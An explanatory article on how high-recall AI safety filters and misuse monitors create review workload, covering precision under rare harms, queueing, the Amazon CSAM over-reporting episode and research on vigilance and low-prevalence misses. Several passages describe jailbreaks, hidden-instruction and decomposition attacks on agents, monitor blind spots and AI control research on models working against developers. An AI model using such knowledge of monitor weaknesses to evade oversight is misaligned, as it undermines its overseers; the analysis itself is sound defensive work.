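# Reviewer workload as a hidden cost of high-recall AI safety filters

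## What safety filters do and who reviews their flags

A safety filter is an automated classifier that scores prompts, model outputs or an AI agent's actions, and flags those that score above a set threshold as possibly harmful. Companies use filters because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Users find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the training. Filters also affect what a company is willing to sell. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says on its privacy pages that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and that extra safeguards on Fable 5, mainly for cybersecurity and biology, allow the company to offer it more widely.

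A flag marks an item as possibly harmful, and often a person then has to read the item and decide whether it is. Where harm is rare, most of what reviewers read is harmless. A filter's published accuracy scores don't measure the time and attention this review takes.

### From a conversation to a flag

A filter's classifier gives each item one or more scores. Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference*, the manual for a commercial image classifier, shows a sample response with scores of 0.98 for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), 0.01 for pornography and 0.01 for anything else. The response also includes a list of reasons for concern, which contains "csam" in this sample and is empty in the sample for a harmless image. A score produces a flag, such as the "csam" entry, when it exceeds a threshold set between 0 and 1. The threshold is a policy choice, and a developer can change it without retraining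 the classifier.

Text filters work similarly, except that the classifier is often a language model itself. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes real-time classifiers that check both users' messages and Claude's answers, and cut off answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These classifiers have to be fast because a user is waiting. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreaks that the fast ones missed.

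OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a two-stage filter for biology and self-harm content. Small, fast classifiers deliberately flag too much, selecting anything that might belong to either subject, and a slower reasoning model then reviews what they selected. A machine therefore does the extra review work, and in some launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute.

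### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Four rates describe how a filter performs. Take an invented case in which a filter screens 1,000 items, 20 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

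The other 73% of flags are harmless. This false-alarm share is easily confused with the false-positive rate, especially because security papers often call the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate". Both are calculated from the same 49 harmless items that were flagged. The false-positive rate is their share of all harmless items, 5%, which sounds like a good filter, while the false-alarm share is their share of all flags, which is what reviewers experience. Some evaluations instead use specificity, the share of harmless content that the filter lets through (95% in the table).

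Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold. Every item that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one, so the filter keeps all its earlier flags and adds new ones. Neither recall nor the false-positive rate can fall. If recall rises to 95% and the false-positive rate to 10%, the filter catches 19 of the 20 harmful items and flags 98 harmless ones. Reviewers then have 117 flags to check instead of 67. Of the 50 additional flags, one is for a harmful item and 49 are false positives.

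Only a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless items avoids this trade-off. In November 2026, OpenAI released one for detecting images of child sexual abuse, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The company estimated that on user-uploaded images it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags would nearly double precision, which agrees with the company's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse.

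A single recall figure can also hide large differences between racial groups. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the new classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. A lower threshold would probably raise the lowest figure but also produce more false positives for all groups.

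Developers often choose high recall because they weigh errors by the loss each causes, and a miss can cause far more than a false positive. Let *M* be the loss from a miss, *F* the loss from a false positive and *p* the probability that an item is harmful. Flagging has the lower expected loss when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which puts the threshold at *F* / (*F* + *M*). If both errors cause the same loss, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss causes a thousand times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.001, and the filter should flag even items that are 99.8% likely to be harmless. The formula makes two questionable assumptions: that the thousandth false positive causes no more loss than the first, and that a harmful item does no damage once flagged.

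No developer can confidently assign a value to *M* for a biological weapon, and Anthropic states that it cannot quantify the risk of catastrophic harm. In practice, developers lean towards caution. OpenAI's *GPT-5* safety documentation describes switching on biological safeguards for one of the GPT-5 models as a precaution, taken without "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's new models often start under stricter policies, which the company adjusts as it learns about real use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

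Developers also face pressure to reduce false positives, even if the filter then misses more. Anthropic set a lower target for false positives in its candidate release systems than in an earlier version that it had opened to outside attackers. It warned that the released system might be less robust for that reason, and because its classifiers were smaller. Some misses also matter less than others. Anthropic worries mainly about attackers who need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and who therefore have to get past the filter repeatedly. In the public test of the earlier version, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got through all eight. The case for very high recall is stronger when a single item is enough to cause harm, as with an image of child abuse, where each viewing harms the child again.

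### Where a flag goes

A flag can lead to an automatic block, a transfer to a weaker model, a request for the user's approval, an entry in the developer's review queue, or a report to an outside body. A single system may use several of these.

When a filter blocks automatically, nobody judges the individual case. The answer stops when the score crosses the threshold, and if the request was harmless, the burden falls entirely on the user. Anthropic lets some customers with a legitimate need use models without the real-time block on outputs. Its staff vet these customers by hand, before any flag is raised, for legitimacy, compliance with policy and information security.

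Blocks can also spread from one request to an account or a whole organisation. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk, according to its developer guide *Safety checks*. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets errors and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. A run of false positives in one team's work could therefore cut off colleagues who never sent a suspicious request. In ChatGPT, OpenAI has added warnings that interrupt attempts to find abuse material. It also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, Newsroom America reports.

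A filter can also transfer a request from the model the user chose to a weaker one, which is a milder form of blocking. Again, no person judges the flag, and a false positive leaves the user with a poorer answer. With an approval prompt, the user judges the flag, as when a coding agent asks for permission before running a risky command. The user also puts up with the needless interruptions, while the developer has no reviewer to pay.

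When a developer runs its own review queue, its employees judge the flagged content. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes a queue for abuse material in which trained experts look at content only after a classifier has flagged it. Reviewers can also use the classifier's score once an item is in the queue. OpenAI's new image classifier gives each image a score to guide human reviewers, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), and a Google tool listed in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* assigns images a priority for review. False positives take up the developer's staff time, and users lose some privacy because a stranger has read a harmless conversation. In child safety, the volume of traumatic material also puts reviewers' mental health at risk.

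Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards moves this queue to the customer. The system grew out of a dispute over Anthropic's decision, starting with Fable 5, to keep customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic kept the data because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and a filter that looks at one request at a time will miss it. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. But many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model under this retention policy.

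Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new arrangement, under which the data can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or stolen credentials. Anything they flag becomes a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its own storage or pull into the software it already uses for security alerts. According to Pogorelec, the case contains no prompts or responses, so whoever picks it up has to read the stored transcripts to find out what happened. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the public beta opened on 23 November 2026, and the customer's team reports its findings back to Anthropic.

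Customers asked for this. Many must follow rules on who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have clearance. They may also know better than an outsider what their agents were supposed to be doing. Anthropic acknowledges that some flags are wrong and lists "clearing false positives" among the tasks people still do. It charges nothing for the service, though customers who keep the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage. The larger expense is probably labour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security chiefs at regulated firms that "the alert queue is now yours to staff".

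Anthropic, or on some platforms the cloud provider, runs the detection, but another company spends the hours that each false positive takes. A developer that reviews its own queue does both. Complaints from large customers may keep the number of flags down, but the company running the detection does not bear the review work directly, and Anthropic's announcement gives no estimate of how many Safety Cases a customer should expect. OpenAI is developing a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). That system also checks for risks across interactions, under a policy that keeps customer content from OpenAI's staff.

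Child abuse material is an exception to that policy. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases, and the company keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers whose data it otherwise discards, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. At least two groups judge a reported case, first the company's reviewers and then the people who receive the report. A false positive that gets reported wastes both groups' time, but the person wrongly reported has the most to lose, starting with their account, because OpenAI bans users it reports.

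Perhaps for this reason, an organisation must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC before it can get access to the new image classifier, which is free (ROOST, *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026).

### Scoring the filter without the reviewer

Most published tests of safety filters don't account for reviewers. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, compared filters on three open datasets in an article produced with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its main measure was the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall; the filter in the table above would score 41%. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model on two moderation datasets. Tests like these compare each flag with a label fixed in advance, so nobody has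 to review the flags.

OpenAI's child-safety classifier has been tested in conditions closer to real use. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers precision in live use and trials with partners. One partner, fal, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. That figure depends on the reviewers' verdicts being correct. If a tired reviewer dismisses a real case, the error lowers the filter's measured precision and is not recorded as the reviewer's mistake.

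In the invented example, 18 of the 67 flagged items are harmful. Suppose a flag has no effect until a person confirms it, and the reviewer recognises 12 of the 18. The filter's recall is still 90%, but together the filter and reviewer stop 12 of the 20 harmful items, or 60%. At the lower threshold, 19 of the 117 flagged items are harmful, and the same reviewer might find more than 12 of them or fewer.

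## How rare harms and high recall produce reviewer load

Reviewer load is the number of flags people must judge in a given period, multiplied by the minutes each one needs. At four minutes a flag, one person would need about four and a half hours to review the 67 flags in the invented example, and would need nearly eight hours for the 117 flags at the lower threshold.

Reviewer load depends on how long alerts take to review as well as how many there are. A reviewer may dismiss fifty copies of one image in a few seconds, while a single Safety Case from Anthropic's enterprise system can require a security analyst to read stored transcripts from several sessions. Load also differs from difficulty, which is the chance of judging an item wrongly. Hard items often take longer and so add to the load, but a reviewer can misjudge a hard item in ten seconds.

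The distress of viewing harmful material needs a different remedy from reviewer load. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* gives two reasons why online platforms report suspected abuse images that none of their staff have viewed. They may have too few reviewers, or they may want to spare their reviewers from seeing the images. Hiring more reviewers solves the shortage, but somebody still has to look at the images.

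### Precision when harm is rare

Precision follows from three of the rates defined earlier. Let *p* be the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* items, *N* × *p* are harmful, and the filter flags *N* × *p* × *r* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *p*) items are harmless, and the filter flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* of those. Dividing the harmful flags by all flags cancels *N* and leaves

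precision = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

This is Bayes' theorem, which uses the probability that a harmful item is flagged to find the probability that a flagged item is harmful. The filter in the earlier table had a precision of 27% when 2% of items were harmful. If only one item in 10,000 were harmful, the filter's precision would be 0.18%.

The ratio of harmful to harmless flags is *p* / (1 − *p*) multiplied by *r* / *f*, where *p* is the prevalence of harm, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so when it is already high, raising it further improves the ratio only slightly. An increase from 95% to 99% improves it by about 4%, but if the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5% in the process, the ratio falls to about a fifth of what it was. For half of all flags to be harmful, the false-positive rate must be about as low as the prevalence.

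Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) brought this calculation to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy far outnumber the sick.

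Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 70% recall and the same false-positive rate, 58% would still be real. He concluded that false positives limit such a detector more than missed attacks do. He assumed plausible figures rather than measuring them, but the conclusion holds as long as intrusions are rare. He expected the problem to grow because faster computers produce more logs, while intrusions don't increase as quickly.

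Axelsson uses "false alarm rate" to mean the false-positive rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found other security papers that use it to mean the share of alarms that are false, and some that use it to mean the share of attacks missed.

### Two filters and a million conversations

Suppose an AI service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Filter A has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Filter B is the same classifier at a lower threshold, with 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. A reviewer needs four minutes for each flag and spends six hours a day on reviews.

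| Per day | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| All flags | 10,094 | 50,094 |
| Precision | 0.94% | 0.20% |
| Number needed to review | 106 | 506 |
| Hours of review | 673 | 3,340 |
| Reviewers | 112 | 557 |

The number needed to review is the average number of flagged items reviewers must judge to find one harmful item. It equals one divided by precision if reviewers recognise every harmful item they open, but a heavy workload makes them more likely to miss some.

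Filter B's average of 506 reviews per harmful conversation caught understates the work needed for each additional catch, because filter A would have made most of the same catches. Moving from A to B adds four catches and 40,000 reviews, or 10,000 reviews per additional catch. Those 10,000 reviews take about 667 hours, roughly a full day's work for 111 people. One in 10,000 of the additional flagged conversations is harmful, the same proportion as in the service's unfiltered traffic. That is still about twenty times the proportion among conversations that filter A leaves unflagged, so the lower threshold does help find harmful conversations. Whether four more catches justify 445 more reviewers depends on how much harm a miss could cause, and they could if the risk is a biological weapon.

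Reviewer load depends mostly on the volume of harmless traffic and the false-positive rate, and hardly at all on prevalence. If 1,000 of the million conversations were harmful instead of 100, filter A would produce 10,940 flags, only 8% more, but about one flag in 12 would be correct, instead of one in 106. If a service's harmless traffic doubles, its review work nearly doubles, even if it attracts no new attackers.

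Four minutes a flag is an assumption, but Erbacher uses a similar pace for security analysts, 12 alerts an hour, or five minutes each. At that pace, the two teams would grow to about 140 and 696 people. Erbacher applies it to a large network that receives 2.5 terabytes of traffic a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets, an error rate he considers typical and perhaps optimistic. The detector would produce about 443,000 false positives an hour, and reviewing them would take about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

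Nobody would staff a network that way, and Erbacher suggests that software could remove duplicate alerts before an analyst sees them. His figure is better read as proof that the false-positive rate is too high than as a staffing forecast. He also says that defenders of such detectors often claim analysts can skip most false positives at a glance. That would bring the average time per flag far below five minutes, but he found no study validating the claim.

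### Waiting in the queue

The figure of 112 reviewers for filter A is a low estimate. Working six hours each, 112 people can judge 10,080 flags a day, 14 fewer than the filter produces, so a backlog would slowly grow. They would also have to work seven days a week. With five-day weeks, the company would need about 157 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

A few more reviewers would stop the backlog from growing, but flags would still have to wait because they arrive in bursts and some take longer to review than others. Reviewers are idle at some hours and behind at others, and they cannot use the idle time to review flags that have not arrived yet. In the simplest textbook model, one reviewer handles flags that arrive at random and take randomly varying times. If *u* is the share of the reviewer's time spent on flags, the average wait is *u* / (1 − *u*) multiplied by the average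 review time. At four minutes a flag, the average wait is 4 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 36 minutes at 90%, 76 minutes at 95% and more than six and a half hours at 99%.

A large team with a shared queue does much better at the same level of use, because each flag goes to the first free reviewer. Waits stay short until the team is almost fully busy, then rise steeply. If flags arrive faster than the team can judge them, waits keep growing. With 120 reviewers, the service could judge 10,800 flags a day, comfortably more than the 10,094 from filter A. If traffic then grew by 10%, about 11,100 flags would arrive each day. After a month, about 9,000 flags would be waiting, and a new one would wait most of a working day for review.

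Review delays matter more when harm happens quickly. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors, safety filters that score an AI agent's work step by step. They gave a monitor credit for timing only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carried out the attacker's goal. When an attacker had hidden instructions in material the agent read, this window had a median length of two messages. An agent can write two messages in seconds, so a reviewer working through a queue would usually be too late unless the system paused the agent at the flag. Pausing protects against the harm, but it also makes users wait for a reviewer whenever the flag is a false positive.

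A backlog can also prevent an effective response to slower harms. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people about the CyberTipline, the system through which American platforms report suspected child abuse to NCMEC, which passes the reports to the police. A single detective could be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, about eight every working day, and one tip could require several search warrants. A former officer described reports waiting behind more urgent cases. By the time the police reached them, the platform had often deleted the account data, which the law then required it to keep for only 90 days. In such cases, the delay defeats the investigation even though the platform detected and reported the material correctly.

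Reviewing the most urgent reports first helps only if reviewers can tell from the reports which ones are urgent. Grossman and colleagues found that two reports, each about a single uploaded image, could look almost identical even though one led nowhere and the other led to a child in danger. One officer said that many big cases had come from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating.

### When capacity sets the threshold

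In a queue, the loss from a false positive depends on how busy reviewers are, but the loss formula treats it as constant. When reviewers are nearly fully occupied, one more false positive takes four minutes of review time and delays every flagged item behind it, including the harmful ones.

Developers can instead start from the number of flags their staff can handle. Ten reviewers can judge 900 flags a day, which allows a false-positive rate of about 0.09% on a million conversations a day. The developer sets the threshold to meet that rate and accepts whatever recall the classifier achieves. Pramod and colleagues say that developers actually choose thresholds this way, based on review capacity rather than a precision target. They offer no survey of companies to support this, but the reasoning is sound. A developer needs only a sample of harmless traffic to limit the false-positive rate, but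 would have to know the prevalence of misuse to aim for a given precision, and test sets usually contain far more misuse than real traffic does.

The false-alarm limits that researchers use are high for a large service. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless runs. In earlier work on AI control, which studies how to supervise models that may be working against their developers, researchers set a limit of 2%. A service with a million conversations a day would need about 1,111 reviewers at the 10% limit and 222 at the 2% limit. These limits make more sense for a company that runs a few thousand agent tasks.

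Some monitors cannot meet even a generous limit, because they give too many harmless runs their highest score. The monitors in the benchmark mostly used language models that rated each step from 1 to 10. If 15% of harmless runs receive a 10, a threshold of 10 flags all of them, and the only stricter setting is to flag nothing.

One of the monitors, running on Google's Gemma 4 model, had this 15% floor in a test of decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. It scored a harmful run above a harmless one about 91% of the time, so it seemed good by a common measure of accuracy. On a million conversations a day, though, it would produce at least about 150,000 flags, enough work for some 1,700 reviewers. A company with enough staff to review a tenth of the flags could pick them at random, but it would then miss about nine in ten of the harmful runs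 that were flagged. It could also add a second classifier to sort the flags, but that classifier might miss some harmful runs too.

The lowest achievable false-alarm rates were much higher for hidden instructions. One monitor gave its top score to 63% of harmless runs, and another to nearly all of them. Every run in this test contained a malicious instruction, which the agent ignored in the harmless runs. Monitors that scored the whole conversation reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it. When the researchers had the first monitor score only the agent's own actions, it caught 99.7% of harmful runs within the 10% limit, which no change of threshold could have achieved.

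These percentages may not carry over to ordinary traffic, because most ordinary conversations contain no attack and a single model wrote the test runs. Real floors could be considerably lower. They would need to be lower to be useful to a large service, since at a limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma 4 had no workable threshold.

### Amazon's reports to the clearing house

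Review capacity limits how inclusive a filter's threshold is only if the company that sets the threshold also does the reviewing. In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models. Its software compared each one with a database of known child abuse material, removed anything that seemed to match and reported it to NCMEC. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Amazon used "an over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that this produced "a high percentage of false positives".

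According to Amazon's transparency report for 2025, the scan produced 1,098,047 reports. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and found that 99.60% were false positives. The number needed to review was therefore 251, between those of filters A and B. Yet if "billions" means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged fewer than 0.06% of harmless items. Abuse material was so rare in the data that even this low rate produced about 250 false reports for every real one.

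Amazon used the same loose threshold to clean its training data and to decide what to report to a child-protection body. The threshold made sense for cleaning. Amazon lost about a million harmless items out of billions, which won't make any model noticeably worse. A false report is a bigger problem because someone outside the company has to deal with it.

Pfefferkorn calculates in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that reports from Amazon's AI division to NCMEC, the clearing house, rose from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. In all of 2025, they made up about one in twenty of the 21.3 million reports counted in NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the image nor its hash, the digital fingerprint used for matching. None of the 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI division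 gave the police anything to act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

NCMEC's staff may not have reviewed all of the million reports Amazon filed. The reports had no image to examine, so staff may have spent very little time on each, and neither NCMEC nor the police have published how many hours they spent. Amazon also filed these reports through a separate account, so staff could tell them apart from the company's other reports. But NCMEC did not learn until January 2026 that many were false positives.

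The unreviewed reports also misled the public. Because Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI", journalists and politicians took 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. According to Amazon, none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

Platforms had been sending unreviewed material to NCMEC, the clearing house, for years. An employee of one platform told Grossman and colleagues that it was "best to over-report", and then asked them whether that was right. This practice can slow the review work as well as shift it to others. Since an appeals court ruling in 2016, NCMEC has not opened files bound for American police unless the platform viewed them first. Since another ruling in 2021, officers often seek a warrant before they look. A platform reviewer could recognise within seconds that an illegal image is being shared as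 a joke, and mark it as a meme. If nobody at the platform looks, an officer may apply for a warrant to learn the same thing.

In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into Amazon and seven other companies. In its reply, Amazon (2026) said it had retracted the 1,093,671 false reports and supplied web addresses, where it had them, for the confirmed ones. By August, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), people at Amazon were checking matches from the public web before the company reported them, so the review work was back with the company that had chosen the threshold.

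Reviewing the items may not have been much work for a company of Amazon's size. If each took 30 seconds, a guess that suits images better than long videos, all 1.1 million would take about 9,150 hours, or a year's work for six full-time reviewers. Amazon says additional filtering has since substantially reduced the false-positive rate, but it has not published the new rate or an estimate of how much abuse material the stricter filter misses.

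## Why people miss more when most alarms are false

In the earlier example, one in every 106 conversations flagged by filter A is harmful. Experiments on radar watching, baggage screening and hospital alerts give reason to doubt that reviewers will always recognise it when they open it, though researchers disagree about how much people miss and why.

Hospital staff often call the problem alert fatigue. The term covers at least four different problems, although *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, treats it as "a unified construct". First, attention declines during a long watch. Second, even rested people miss rare things more often than common ones. Third, people learn to distrust an alarm that is usually wrong. Fourth, people with too many items to judge give each one too little time.

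### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a reviewer might miss harmful conversations. Suppose each flagged conversation gives the reviewer an impression of harm. The impression is stronger on average for harmful conversations, but it varies enough that some harmless ones seem worse than some harmful ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions for the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong the impression must be before the reviewer calls a conversation harmful. A reviewer can miss harmful conversations either because low sensitivity makes them hard to tell from harmless ones or because the criterion is so strict that even suspicious conversations don't meet it.

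Let *H* be the reviewer detection rate, the share of harmful flagged items that the reviewer recognises, and *W* the share of harmless ones that the reviewer wrongly confirms. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*W*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(90%) is 1.28. The criterion lies −*z*(*W*) standard deviations above the average harmless item.

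A reviewer who recognises 90% of harmful items and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless ones has a *d′* of 2.9. If those figures fall to 70% and 0.8%, *d′* is still 2.9, and the reviewer has only become stricter about confirming items as harmful. If recognition falls to 70% while wrong confirmations stay at 5%, *d′* drops to 2.2. The reviewer misses 30% of harmful items in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from the miss rate alone which change has occurred.

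The two changes need different remedies. The stricter reviewer can return to 90% by accepting weaker evidence, which also returns wrong confirmations to the original 5%. If the reviewer with lower sensitivity did the same, wrong confirmations would rise to about 19%, or about 1,900 a day across filter A's harmless flags. That reviewer needs rest, more time or better evidence.

### Attention during a long watch

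During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which participants watched a pointer move one step round a blank dial every second and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about 1% of its movements, which is close to the proportion of harmful items among filter A's flags.

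Detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely. A telephone message urging participants to try harder produced a sharp improvement, but telling them in advance when to expect more of the skips they had to detect had no effect.

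Researchers still disagree about whether people on a long watch become less sensitive to signals or stricter about what they report. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute through 75 years of experiments. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found losses of sensitivity in many other tasks. Critics replied that many of these losses were artefacts of how sensitivity was calculated. Participants who raise almost no false alarms at the start cannot raise many fewer later, so when they become stricter, the calculation can show a loss of sensitivity that did not occur.

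People may also stop paying attention for a while. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a method that allowed for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses and no longer found evidence of lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to dismiss every reported loss of sensitivity, but a stricter criterion is the more consistent finding. One explanation is that people initially overestimate how often targets appear, then demand more evidence as they learn how rare targets are.

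Detection probably declines less for someone reviewing flags than it did in Mackworth's experiment. His participants missed a signal if they looked away from the dial at the wrong second, but a flagged conversation stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and found no decline in detection when signals remained in view.

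### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. It differs from the vigilance decrement, in which people miss more as a session goes on.

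In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff tested whether people really fail to see rare targets. Twenty adults searched pictures of up to 18 objects for a tool, such as a hammer, and were told to treat the task like airport security. Ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Missed by the group without the key | Missed by the group with the key, before corrections | Missed by the group with the key, after corrections |
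|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly, out of habit. Corrections removed most of the extra misses but may not have removed all of them, because misses still rose from 4% to 10%. That rise was not statistically significant, but a test with ten people could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

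For the group without the key, the average rates give a *d′* of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while the criterion rises from 2.5 to 3.2. These estimates are rough, since participants made only four to seven false alarms in total at each level, but they agree with a much larger body of evidence. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, and their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

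A stricter criterion is sensible up to a point. If one flag in 106 is harmful, a reviewer who considers both kinds of error equally bad should confirm a flag only if its contents are at least 105 times as likely to come from a harmful conversation as from a harmless one. But if a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, the reviewer's threshold should fall, as the filter's does. The required ratio is then about 0.1, so the reviewer should confirm even some flags whose contents are more likely to come from a harmless conversation. Reviewers who adjust for the rarity of harmful flags but not for the greater harm of a miss will be far too strict.

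People may find this hard to correct by effort alone. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. False alarms also increased, as expected if people had become more willing to say a target was present.

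The experiments differ from safety review in ways that could weaken the effect. Fleck and Mitroff's participants judged 1,400 pictures at an average of less than three seconds per picture. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day, and a 2003 study found no significant effect of prevalence on their accuracy. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that later experiments did find the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers radiologists miss in breast screening. He extrapolated this from his experiments, and no one has counted such cases directly.

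Whether people get feedback could determine the direction of the shift. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even stricter when they learned after each search whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead responded to rarity by widening the rare category to include milder cases. Deciding whether a conversation counts as harmful is partly a sorting task, and a reviewer who dismisses a harmful one may never learn of the mistake. Reviewers could therefore drift towards confirming borderline material, which would produce more wrong confirmations instead of more misses.

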